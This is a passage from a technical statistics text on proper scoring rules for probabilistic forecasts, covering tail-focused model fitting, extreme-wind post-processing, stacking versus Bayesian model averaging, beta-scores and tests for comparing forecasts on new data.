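| Either tail and log score | That tail's score | More than 1,500 |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to give up the log score. If detecting a gain takes 1,500 forecasts, the average gain is only about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the score differences. For the upper tail, the estimate had not settled after 5,000 forecasts. With 30 degrees of freedom, no realistic number of forecasts would be enough to detect the upper-tail gain. With the mean fixed at zero, no comparison significantly favoured fitting to the rule used for evaluation.

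These numbers are also too low for planning. If the true gain and variance equal the values in the formula, a test with n* forecasts detects the gain only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many forecasts. For daily returns, 1,500 forecasts cover about six years and 3,000 cover twelve. A non-significant difference after two years is therefore weak evidence that fitting to the chosen rule has no benefit.

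### Pools and real returns

Forecasters often combine several models in a linear pool, a weighted average of their forecast distributions. Martin and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous error. They pooled three normal models that each missed part of this pattern, fitting the models to 1,000 observations and the weights to the next 50.

When the true errors were skewed, fitting to the upper 10% tail gave a score of −0.191 there, against −0.207 for the log-score fit. When the errors were normal or had symmetric heavy tails, the log-score fit was best under all six rules. Martin and colleagues conclude that the pool was then close enough to the truth that the log score's efficiency determined the result. The short period for estimating the weights probably also contributed, since only about five of 50 observations fall in a 10% tail.

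The real data were daily returns on the S&P 500 and on an index of emerging-market stocks, with more than 3,500 forecasts for each between 2006 and May 2020. The models were a normal distribution with constant variance, a GARCH model, and a stochastic volatility model with random price jumps. The table gives scores for the lower 10% tail.

| Model | S&P 500, log-score fit | S&P 500, tail fit | Emerging markets, log-score fit | Emerging markets, tail fit |
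|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −0.475 | −0.403 | −0.518 | −0.450 |
| GARCH | −0.359 | −0.337 | −0.400 | −0.383 |
| Volatility with jumps | −0.414 | −0.413 | −0.462 | −0.471 |
| Pool of all three | −0.366 | −0.348 | −0.410 | −0.392 |

The crudest model gains most from the change of rule. But for both indices, the GARCH model fitted to the log score does better in the tail than the crudest model fitted to that tail. The most elaborate model, which includes jumps, gains nothing on one index and loses on the other. Sampling error may be part of the reason, because this model has more parameters to estimate.

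A user who wants accurate tails must also decide which aspect of the tail matters. For the S&P 500, fitting the GARCH model to the quantile score at the 5% level improved that score from −0.156 to −0.129. Fitting it to the censored likelihood score for the lower 10% tail worsened the same quantile score to −0.288. The constant-variance model showed no comparable loss, so the problem may be specific to the GARCH fit. Still, a bank that needs a 5% quantile should fit to the quantile score instead of assuming that any tail-focused rule will give a good quantile forecast.

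Sun, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts for risk management*, report that tail-focused fitting also improved forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall, as well as the results of hedging with futures on the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. The study is useful evidence because it measures the outcome of a decision in addition to a score.

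### Training for extreme winds

Weather forecasters face the same choice when they train statistical models to correct the output of physics-based ones. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) fitted linear models of UK wind speeds to the threshold-weighted CRPS. This improved forecasts of extreme winds and worsened forecasts of ordinary ones.

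They also tried an improper score, multiplying each case's CRPS by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed. On days with extreme winds, the resulting forecasts had a 26% better CRPS than forecasts from ordinary training. But their Brier score for whether an extreme wind would occur was 18% worse, because they predicted extremes too often. Scoring only the extreme cases is therefore misleading in training as well as in evaluation.

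Improving forecasts of extreme winds does not have to worsen forecasts of ordinary ones. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) found a strong trade-off between the two in linear models for the Netherlands. With the best neural networks and a carefully tuned weight, however, forecasts of extremes improved without a significant loss elsewhere. A likely reason is that a network can change its forecasts for stormy conditions and leave the others almost unchanged, while a linear model uses the same coefficients for both.

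*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether users can rely on forecasts of extremes without adjusting them. Forecasts are tail calibrated above a threshold if outcomes exceed the threshold as often as predicted and the forecast distribution above the threshold is calibrated for the outcomes that exceed it.

One study compared three models for forecasting wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations: a linear model, a neural network that outputs a normal distribution cut off at zero, and a generative network with no fixed distributional shape. The threshold for extremes was 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. After ordinary training with the CRPS, none of the three was reliably calibrated for extremes, not even the more flexible models. All 100 versions of the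 generative network were miscalibrated in the tail.

They then tried two changes to training. One added five times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS, which gives thresholds above 12.5 six times the weight of those below. The other added a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows how results on new data changed relative to ordinary training.

| Model | Tail miscalibration, weighted score | CRPS, weighted score | Tail miscalibration, direct penalty | CRPS, direct penalty |
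|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45% lower | 0.09% worse | 65% lower | 4.77% worse |
| Neural network | 49% lower | 0.11% worse | 2% lower | 0.12% worse |
| Generative network | 49% lower | 0.15% worse | 57% lower | 0.98% worse |

The weighted score looks like the better compromise because it roughly halved tail miscalibration while only slightly worsening CRPS, though it also worsened the linear model's overall calibration by 14%. Surprisingly, the threshold-weighted CRPS improved by less than 0.5% for all three models. Someone looking only at that score would have concluded that the change made almost no difference.

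The benefit of the added terms also depended on how well calibrated a network's tails already were. The 100 versions of each network differed only in the randomness of training and had nearly the same CRPS, but their tail calibration varied widely. Versions with poor tail calibration improved most, and those that were already well calibrated sometimes got slightly worse.

### Model error against sampling error

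Research on decision problems helps explain when the gain is worth the extra noise. It compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood with fitting it to minimize the loss from the resulting decisions, which is the decision-induced score with the sign reversed. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) shows that, with enough data, maximum likelihood leads to better decisions if the model is correct, while minimizing the decision loss does better if the model is wrong.

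Real models lie in between, so the size of the error matters. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, measure it by the difference in expected cost between the two best-fitting parameters. Write δ for the corresponding difference in expected score under the chosen rule. Relative to the best member of the family, the expected losses after n observations are roughly

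Log-score fit: δ + A/n

Fit to the chosen rule: B/n

A and B measure the effect of sampling error. If the model is nearly correct, B is larger than A because the log score is more efficient. Fitting to the chosen rule then does better than fitting to the log score once n exceeds (B − A)/δ. For the censored likelihood score and a nearly correct model with k parameters, B is about k/2, so k/(2δ) observations are enough. With three parameters, that is about 30 observations for a potential gain δ of 0.05, but it may be 1,500 for a gain of 0.001. If the model is badly wrong, B can be larger, and more observations may be needed.

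*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third method, which uses no model and picks the action that would have cost least on past data. The paper proves that likelihood fitting does best when the model's error is small relative to sampling error, and that the method without a model does best when the model's error is relatively large. When the two errors are similar, any of the three methods may do best, though fitting the model to the cost did best in the paper's simulations of a shop deciding how much stock to order.

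Evidence that a model is wrong is not enough to justify a new rule, because some errors do almost no harm. Lan and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to (1 + tz)e^(−z²/2) wherever this is positive, with a small positive t. It is never normal, but 1 + tz is close to e^(tz), so the density is close to that of a normal distribution with mean t. A normal model with a free mean can therefore fit it closely, whichever rule the forecaster uses.

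### A check before changing the rule

The forecaster should begin with the log-score fit and check whether it is accurate where the user needs it to be. For a region of interest, this means summing the region's forecast probabilities over a set of new cases and comparing the total with the number of outcomes that fell there. If 1,000 independent cases each have a forecast probability of 10%, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a count of 92 would be unremarkable but 60 would clearly indicate a problem. Checking the shape of the forecast inside the region requires a separate calibration histogram. If both checks look right, fitting to a different rule would gain little.

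If something is wrong, the next step is to refit the model to the chosen rule and compare the two fits by that rule on the training data. The new fit will always score at least as well on that data, and its lead usually overstates the gain on new data. A tiny lead therefore suggests that adjusting the current parameters cannot fix the problem. Nearly identical parameters from fits to opposite tails suggest the same. The remedy is to estimate a parameter that was held fixed or to try a model with a more suitable shape. The forecaster should also fit the revised model to the log score, because it may solve the problem without being fitted to the chosen rule.

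Even when fitting to the chosen rule offers a worthwhile gain, it requires enough data. A rough minimum sample size for fitting with the censored likelihood score is k/(2δ), and n* is the number of new forecasts needed to confirm the gain. Counting the outcomes in the region also helps, since 1,000 observations contain only about ten from a 1% tail. Wessel and colleagues dealt with this shortage in 2024 by fitting one model to groups of weather stations with similar winds.

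Finally, the forecaster should score the new fit by the log score, the CRPS and a rule for the opposite tail. A large loss on these scores may be acceptable to a single user, but it rules out publishing the forecast for general use. If several people depend on the same forecast, fitting to the sum of the ordinary score and a weighted score is safer than fitting to the weighted score alone. The forecaster can start by giving the weighted score a small weight and stop increasing it when the losses elsewhere outweigh the gain in the region that score emphasizes.

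## Selecting and weighting models under the chosen rule

Bayes factors and model averaging, the standard Bayesian tools for choosing or combining models, compare models by total log score, even if the forecaster cares about a different rule. They also assume that one of the candidates is true. If none is, model averaging can still put all the weight on a single wrong model.

### How averaging weights collapse

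Suppose neither of two models is true, and model A's log score averages 0.05 higher than model B's over 200 observations. The total difference is 10, so the Bayes factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With equal prior probabilities, Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 0.99995. Yet A's density at the outcomes was only about 5% higher than B's, as a geometric average.

The log Bayes factor grows like n times the difference between the models' KL divergences from the truth, with random variation of order √n (Dawid and Musio, 2014, *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*). Even a tiny difference therefore eventually outweighs the random variation, but in moderate samples the variation can be as large as the better model's expected lead. If the score differences in the example have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of about 14. About one sample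 in four would then favour B, and about one in nine would favour B by more than 1,000 to 1.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this instability in a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the US economy. The published analysis gave one version a probability of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, some version had a probability above 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, and five different versions reached that level at least once. Their analysis of regression models suggests that this overconfidence is most likely when the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways or understate the variability of the data.

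The weights can also change for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which widening a parameter's prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly changes the forecast but divides the model's posterior odds by about 10. Adding a second copy of a model to the list doubles that model's total weight relative to the others.

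If the weights are still exponentials of total scores, they can collapse onto one candidate even after a switch to another scoring rule. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2025) shows this by simulation.

### Scoring each model on outcomes it has not seen

To select a model under the chosen rule, the forecaster can use each candidate to predict every outcome from the ones before it, then add up the candidate's scores. Under the log score, the total is the model's log marginal likelihood. Under a decision-induced score, it is the utility that acting on the model's forecasts would have earned. Dawid and Musio prove that, under suitable conditions, the true model eventually has the highest total if it is among the candidates. If none is true, the model with the best long-run average score under the chosen rule generally has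 the highest total.

Dawid and Musio were mainly interested in improper priors, which do not integrate to 1 and make the Bayes factor depend on an arbitrary constant. The Hyvärinen score removes that constant because it uses only derivatives of the log density.

One-step-ahead scoring suits time series because it matches how the forecaster will use the model. For data without a natural order, the total under most rules depends on an arbitrary ordering, and the first few forecasts depend heavily on the prior. Leave-one-out scoring avoids both problems:

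LOO = (1/n) Σ S(P₋ᵢ, yᵢ)

Here P₋ᵢ is the forecast of outcome i from all the other outcomes. With the log score, the sum estimates the expected log predictive density (ELPD), a standard measure in Bayesian model comparison.

Refitting every model n times is slow, but the forecaster can approximate the refits by reweighting draws from the full posterior. To remove outcome i, each draw θ gets a weight proportional to 1/p(yᵢ | θ), or exp(−w S(P_θ, yᵢ)) for a generalised posterior. A few draws may get very large weights, so Pareto smoothed importance sampling replaces the largest weights with values from a fitted Pareto distribution. The fit also gives a diagnostic, k̂. If k̂ exceeds 0.7 for an outcome, the usual advice is to refit the model without that outcome. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

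Exponentiating leave-one-out totals can also put nearly all the weight on one model. Yao and colleagues reduce this effect by randomly reweighting the observations many times, calculating the model weights each time and averaging them. In the example with a total lead of 10 and a standard deviation of 14, this gives model A a weight of about 0.76 instead of 0.99995. In their simulations, the averaged weights did better than plain exponential weights, but choosing the weights directly did better still.

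### Why a pool of wrong models can beat each one

Stacking chooses the weights of a linear pool to maximise the pool's own score on outcomes that the models have not seen:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ S(Σₖ wₖPₖ,₋ᵢ, yᵢ), with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

In the earlier example of an event with probability 0.7, the log score ranks a forecast of 0.5 above one of 0.88, and the Brier score ranks them the other way. A weighted average of the two with 53% of the weight on 0.88 gives 0.7, so the weights chosen under any strictly proper rule approach these values as data accumulate.

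For the CRPS, the benefit of pooling has an exact formula. If the pool gives forecast B a share λ and forecast A the rest, then for every outcome y

S(pool, y) = (1 − λ)S(A, y) + λS(B, y) + λ(1 − λ) d(A, B)

The last term is a bonus that depends only on how much the two forecasts differ. Mixing a little of B into A improves on A alone whenever A's expected lead over B is smaller than d(A, B). The same formula holds for the Brier score.

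Mixing a small share of model B into model A improves the average log score whenever the average of p_B(Y)/p_A(Y) is above 1. This can happen even if B alone scores much worse than A, because a few outcomes to which A gives almost no density can raise the average above 1 if B gives them far more.

The two normal fits from the earlier example, where 5% of outcomes were wild, show how much this can help.

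| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow normal, s = 1.10 | −3.49 | −0.908 |
| Wide normal, s = 2.44 | −2.31 | −1.033 |
| Pool fitted to the log score, 1/8 wide | −1.98 | −0.908 |
| Pool fitted to the CRPS, 1/20 wide | −1.99 | −0.907 |
| Truth | −1.67 | −0.904 |

Model averaging would put nearly all the weight on the wide normal. Either pool has a much better log score than both normals, with almost no loss in CRPS. The two rules still choose different weights, but the choice of rule now matters very little.

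Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, give a similar example in which the better of two models has an expected log score of −269.1 over 100 observations and the worse has −307.5. Model averaging gives the worse model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best pool gives it a weight of 9.2% and scores −230.3, close to the true distribution's −225.3.

They also forecast seven US economic series one quarter ahead from 1966 to 2010 with three models: an equilibrium model based on economic theory, a vector autoregression that predicts each series from past values of all seven, and a factor model that summarises many series with a few common influences. The table gives average log scores.

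| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1985–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model | −6.187 | −4.760 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.295 | −4.477 |
| Factor model | −6.107 | −4.809 |
| Pool, best weights in hindsight | −5.801 | −4.388 |
| Pool, equal weights | −5.803 | −4.493 |

From the early 1970s, model averaging gave nearly all the weight to the factor model, although the factor model was the worst of the three from 1985 to 2007. The equal-weight pool is the fairest comparison because its weights do not depend on the outcomes. Over the whole period, the density it gave the actual outcomes was about 35% higher, as a geometric average, than the factor model's.

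Pooling can make the forecast too wide when the models differ mainly in their centres. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the truth is N(3.4, 1) and the candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). Model averaging settles on N(3, 1), which has a KL divergence of 0.08. A pool with 60% on N(3, 1) and 40% on N(4, 1) reduces the divergence to about 0.011, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1. No pool of these candidates can match the truth, but a normal model with an adjustable centre could. Yao and colleagues would ideally build such a larger model, and they treat stacking as the practical alternative.

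A linear pool is also unsuitable for combining independent evidence. Tammet and colleagues explain that averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies. If two sources with independent evidence each raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the combined probability is 0.94, but any linear pool gives 0.8.

### Estimating the weights

The weights are usually easy to compute. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) shows that, for the CRPS and related scores, finding the best weights is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves reliably. Stacking by squared error is less suitable because it uses only each forecast's mean. In the example with eight normals, a pool with 66% on N(1, 1) and 34% on N(8, 1) has the correct mean of 3.4 and would tie for the lowest squared error, even though hardly any outcomes fall near 8.

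Sampling error is the harder problem. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) points out that, on the training data, the best pool's average CRPS cannot be worse than its best component's. This need not hold on new data, and equal weights often beat estimated ones. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, good weights are particularly hard to find when the record of past forecasts is short.

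Wadsworth and Niemi offer a compromise, a generalised posterior for the weights themselves:

p(w | data) ∝ prior(w) × exp(η × total score of the pool)

The prior can favour equal weights, and η controls how quickly the data outweigh it. Because the pool is now the model, the posterior can concentrate on a mixture instead of a single candidate. For time series, the method multiplies each past score by 0.98 for every period since the forecast, so weekly forecasts from a year ago count about a third as much as the latest ones. In simulations and on forecasts of US flu hospitalisations from the 2023–24 season, it often outperformed both model averaging and equal weights.

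According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the weights do not measure how much each model contributes to the pool's log score, so they are not a ranking of the models. For example, two nearly identical models can split the weight that one would get alone, and dropping either would then barely lower the score.

A pool can also balance the needs of different users. Wessel and colleagues combined a wind forecast trained on the ordinary CRPS with one trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS. With 60% of the weight on the first, the pool kept much of the second forecast's improvement for extreme winds and lost less in ordinary CRPS. Forecasters can change this balance by changing the weight, whereas with a weighted training score they would have to refit the model.

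### One score to update, predict and evaluate

Sometimes the user needs a single model, for example to explain a result or to report one set of estimates. Leave-one-out selection under a new rule then raises the question of which posterior should produce the forecasts. Choi and colleagues use the same rule throughout:

1. Compute each model's generalised posterior with a scale of w = 1.
2. Average the model's densities over this posterior to get a forecast.
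3. Score the leave-one-out forecasts by the same rule and select the model with the highest average.

Their rules are Bregman scores, which come from a smooth, strictly convex function φ:

S(P, y) = φ′(p(y)) − ∫ [φ′(p(x))p(x) − φ(p(x))] dx

Choosing φ(u) = u log u gives the log score, and the procedure becomes ordinary Bayesian updating with ELPD. Choosing φ(u) = u^β/[β(β − 1)] gives the β-score.

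Choi and colleagues justify the averaging step by showing that the averaged density has the smallest divergence, averaged over the posterior, from the model's individual densities. The same holds for any proper rule because, if the truth were a density drawn at random from the posterior, the outcome would follow the averaged density, so forecasting that density would have the best expected score.

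With β above 1, the β-score limits the effect of one surprising outcome because the term containing the outcome, p(y)^(β−1)/(β − 1), is bounded. This protection weakens as β approaches 1. If the density never exceeds 0.4, the term can vary by at most 0.4 for β = 2, but by about 9 for β = 1.1 and 99 for β = 1.01. Choi and colleagues also prove that if two models' scores differ by at most C on any outcome, replacing a share ε of the data-generating distribution with anything else changes the expected difference in their scores by at most 2εC.

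As data accumulate, the procedure selects the model whose best-fitting member has the smallest divergence from the truth under the chosen score. The proof requires a single best model and bounded densities, among other conditions. It does not cover the log score, which has no lower limit.

If the forecaster updates with one score and evaluates with another, each model converges on the member that fits best under the updating score, and the evaluation score then ranks those members. The selected model may not be the best under either score.

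This can happen in the example with 5% wild outcomes when we compare the family N(0, s²), with s unknown, against the fixed forecast N(0.5, 1). The fixed forecast has an expected log score of −4.02 and an expected CRPS of −0.976.

| Updating score | Evaluation score | Family N(0, s²) | N(0.5, 1) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Log score | −2.31 | −4.02 | Family |
| CRPS | CRPS | −0.908 | −0.976 | Family |
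| Log score | CRPS | −1.033 | −0.976 | N(0.5, 1) |

A forecaster who fits and compares the models with the same rule will select the family, whether that rule is the log score or the CRPS. Fitting with the log score and comparing with the CRPS selects the off-centre forecast instead, because the log score picks a member of the family that does badly on the CRPS. But if the forecaster can only issue forecasts from ordinary updating, this mixed comparison is the relevant one, since it measures how well those forecasts will serve the user.

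### Three comparisons that change with β

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on the contaminated data described earlier, in which a fifth of the outcomes are outliers. The candidates were a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown centre, and a t distribution centred at 3 with unknown tail thickness. They simulated 100 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. As the sample grew, the log score selected the off-centre t distribution more often, while the larger β values they tried, up to 1.1, selected the normal more often.

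A small change in β can reverse the ranking. For two fixed distributions, N(0, 1) and a t distribution centred at 3 with two degrees of freedom, the expected scores are equal at a β of about 1.05.

The second comparison tested two curves on 85 measurements of how fast the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* grows at temperatures from about 0 to 39 °C. The bilinear curve rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line, while the Analytis–Kontodimas curve is smooth. Under the log score, the bilinear curve led by 16.09 in total, with a standard error of 7.70. Exponentiating that lead would give odds of nearly ten million to one, although the lead is only about twice its standard error. The smooth curve scored higher at every β above 1 that was tried. The three most influential measurements accounted for 21% of the total absolute difference between the curves under the log score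 and 5.3% at β = 2, compared with the 3.5% expected if all measurements had counted equally.

The third comparison concerned cuts and holes in shoe soles, which forensic examiners use to link a shoe to a print. The data, a synthetic version of a real database, contained 625 marks on five shoes. One model used only a mark's general position on the sole. Another also used whether that part of the sole touches the ground, and gave marks on parts that don't a probability of practically zero.

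One of the 625 marks was away from the contact surface. The model with contact information lost roughly 500 in log score on that mark, enough to cancel an average lead of 0.8 on each of the other 624. The log score therefore selected the position-only model, while every β above 1 that was tried selected the model with contact information. That model does better on the vast majority of marks, but it is wrong to give marks away from the contact surface zero probability, as the exceptional mark shows. Giving them a small probability would correct the error, and the forecaster could then compare the models by log score again. The correction matters in court, where a model that understates the chance of a coincidental match makes the evidence against a suspect look stronger than it is.

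### Setting β without discarding what matters

Choi and colleagues treat β as part of the choice of score, not as a setting to optimise. They recommend reporting results for a range of β values that includes 1, and they leave open how to choose β in a principled way.

One practical guide is how much an unusual outcome influences the fitted model. Compared with the log score, the β-score multiplies an outcome's influence on the parameters by p(y)^(β−1). The table shows this factor for a normal model, relative to its value at the centre.

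| β | 3 standard deviations out | 5 standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 64% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0004% |

A user who wants outcomes three standard deviations out to keep at least half their influence should therefore set β below about 1.15. These are the model's standard deviations, so if the model is too narrow, ordinary outcomes will also lose influence.

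The measurement units also matter. Converting metres to centimetres divides every β-score by 100^(β−1). This doesn't change the ranking of fixed forecasts, but with w = 1 the posterior concentrates more slowly, as if the forecaster had chosen a smaller w. Standardising the data first at least makes the choice of scale explicit.

Raising β limits the influence of outliers, but in the shoe data it also reduced the advantage of models with spatial detail, because the integral in the score penalises uneven probabilities. In another simulation, Choi and colleagues compared two wrong models of counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. One described the extra variability but omitted a predictor, and the other was a Poisson model with every predictor. The log score selected the first more often as the sample grew, while β values of 1.2 and 1.4 selected the Poisson model more often.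 A hospital that used such a Poisson model to plan beds would forecast average demand better but underestimate how often demand surges.

When the ranking changes with β, the forecaster should check which outcomes cause the change before choosing a value. If they are the crashes, floods or surges that the user needs to prepare for, a larger β hides the model's most important failure. The forecaster should then keep the log score, use a rule for the relevant region, or add to the pool a model that can produce such outcomes.

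## Comparing forecasts on new data

A fair comparison uses outcomes that were not used to fit, select or weight the forecasts. The competing forecasts should cover the same cases and use only information available at the time. For economic data, this means the figures as published then, because later revisions contain information that no forecaster could have had.

### Fixing the rule in advance

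In the example with 5% wild outcomes, the two normal fits swap ranks when the rule changes from the log score to the CRPS, so anyone who picks the rule after seeing the scores can pick the winner. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, advise choosing the scoring function before looking at the data and telling the forecasters which one it is. Forecasters with a wrong model also need to know the rule so that they can fit the model to it.

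The organiser should at the same time settle the other choices that can change the ranking, including the region or weight in a weighted rule, the test period, and how to handle missing forecasts. For example, if forecasters can skip days without a penalty, they can improve their average CRPS by skipping the volatile ones.

### Computing scores from simulated draws

A Bayesian forecast often exists only as MCMC output. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways of turning m draws into a forecast distribution. The first uses the parameter draws θᵢ, and the others use outcomes Xᵢ simulated from those parameters. The table shows whether each approximation converges to the exact forecast, as measured by the score's divergence, as the number of draws grows.

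| Method | Forecast distribution | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parameters | Average of the model's distributions for each θᵢ | Yes, under some conditions | Yes, if the mean is finite |
| Empirical distribution | Probability 1/m on each Xᵢ | Not available, as there is no density | Yes, if the mean is finite |
| Kernel density | Average of narrow curves centred on each Xᵢ | Only under strict conditions | Yes, under the same conditions |
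| Normal approximation | Normal with the mean and variance of the Xᵢ | Only if the exact forecast is normal | Only if the exact forecast is normal |

With the mixture of parameters, the log score is

log[(1/m) Σ p(y | θᵢ)]

The forecast's log score is the logarithm of the average density across parameter draws. If two draws give the outcome densities of 0.1 and 0.4, the score is log 0.25 = −1.39. Averaging the logarithms instead gives −1.61, which is the average score of the individual parameter values.

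For the CRPS of the empirical distribution, the quickest method is to sort the draws from smallest to largest and calculate

−(2/m²) Σ (X₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m × 1{y < X₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½)

With draws of 1, 2 and 4 and an outcome of 3, this gives −(2/9)(1 + 1.5 + 0.5) = −0.67. Averaging the distances between all pairs of draws gives the same answer, but 10,000 draws form 100 million pairs.

Computing the CRPS from m independent draws lowers, and so worsens, the expected score by ½E|X − X′|/m. For a standard normal forecast, this is 0.056 with 10 draws and 0.011 with 50. The bias could decide a comparison between two weather models that use different numbers of simulations. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of the sorted formula that removes it for independent draws. The correction hardly matters for MCMC output with thousands of draws.

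Kernel density estimates are risky for the log score because their tails depend on the kernel instead of the model. Suppose the exact forecast is a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, and the largest of 1,000 draws is 4. If the outcome is 6, the exact log score is −10.5. A normal kernel with the usual rule for its width gives about −30.8 because the density falls off very quickly beyond the largest draw, and a single case like this can reverse a ranking.

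Krüger and colleagues found the same weakness in 1,000 simulated repetitions with autocorrelated draws. Under the log score, the quality of the kernel estimates varied widely even with large samples. A mixture of parameters with 50 draws had a lower median divergence than a kernel estimate with 20,000. Under the CRPS, 150 draws were enough. Krüger and colleagues also forecast US economic growth for 74 quarters, repeating the simulation 16 times with different random seeds. The mixture's average scores varied least between runs.

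The mixture of parameters is therefore the best choice when the model's density is available for each θ. Otherwise, the empirical distribution with the CRPS works well. The normal approximation is acceptable only if the user wants to judge just the mean and variance, as with the Dawid–Sebastiani score. With any of these methods, repeating the simulation with a new seed is a useful check that the scores change by much less than the difference between the competing forecasts' scores.

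If the model is wrong, a crude approximation may happen to forecast better than the exact predictive distribution. Krüger and colleagues recommend improving the model in that case rather than relying on the approximation.

### Testing the average difference

Let dₜ = S(Aₜ, yₜ) − S(Bₜ, yₜ) be the difference between the scores of forecasts A and B in case t, and let d̄ be its average over n cases. A positive d̄ favours A. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, divides d̄ by its standard error:

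DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_K)

Here γ₀ is the variance of dₜ, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. If the two forecasts have equal expected scores, DM is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The covariances matter because one surprise can affect several scores in a row. A forecast made h days ahead cannot use information from those h days, and consecutive forecasts share most of those days. K should therefore be at least h − 1, and larger if the differences are correlated for other reasons, such as persistent volatility. Estimated covariances can make V negative, so statisticians often prevent this by multiplying γₖ by 1 − k/(K + 1).

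Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.08 over 200 two-day-ahead forecasts, with γ₀ = 0.25 and γ₁ = 0.10.

| Treatment of dependence | V | Standard error | DM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.25 | 0.035 | 2.26 | 0.02 |
| γ₁ multiplied by ½ | 0.35 | 0.042 | 1.91 | 0.06 |
| γ₁ in full | 0.45 | 0.047 | 1.69 | 0.09 |

The lead looks significant only if the analyst ignores the dependence. With γ₁ included in full, the 200 forecasts contain about as much information as 111 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.17. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a lead twice the observed one. The interval is more informative than the p-value, especially for tail forecasts, where confirming a gain can take more than 1,500 cases.

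The test assumes that the differences have a stable mean and a stable pattern of dependence. Frazier and Poskitt (2025) argue in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* that this assumption often fails when the models have estimated parameters or the series is unstable. The normal approximation is also poor when a few extreme cases dominate the average, as they can under the log score.

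### When the better forecast depends on conditions

Two forecasts can have equal average scores even though each is better in different conditions. Giacomini and White proposed a test in 2006 of whether information available at the time of the forecast predicts which one will score better. Its null hypothesis is

E[dₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = 0 for every t

The analyst chooses q quantities known at time t, usually including a constant, and puts them in a vector hₜ. With Zₜ = hₜdₜ₊₁ and its average Z̄, the statistic for one-step-ahead forecasts is

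GW = n Z̄ᵀ Ω⁻¹ Z̄, where Ω is the average of ZₜZₜᵀ

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. For forecasts further ahead, Ω must include covariance terms, as V does.

For example, suppose half of 200 days follow a calm day and half follow a volatile one. A scores 0.1 better than B on average after calm days and 0.1 worse after volatile ones, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is also zero. If hₜ contains a constant and a variable that is 1 after volatile days and −1 after calm ones, then Z̄ = (0, −0.1), both diagonal entries of Ω are 0.26, the other entries are zero, and GW = 200 × 0.01/0.26 = 7.7. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 5.99. The user could switch between A and B according to the previous day's volatility,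 but should test the switching rule on further data before relying on it.

The Giacomini–White test can be used on an unstable series, but forecasters must fit their models to a limited window of past data, such as the latest 500 days, and the dependence between observations must fade as the time between them grows.

### Checking results as they arrive

Both tests assume that the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. Someone who recalculates the p-value after every outcome and stops at the first one below 0.05 will find a false difference far more than 5% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, a false finding is practically certain.

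*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval for each point in time. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to its point in time, so the analyst can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

The method rests on a betting argument. Let Dₜ be the sum of the differences so far, each measured from its expected value given the past. If no difference exceeds c in absolute value, then for any λ

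Lₜ = exp(λDₜ − λ²c²t/2)

behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the probability that such wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Averaging Lₜ over a normal distribution of λ values gives the interval

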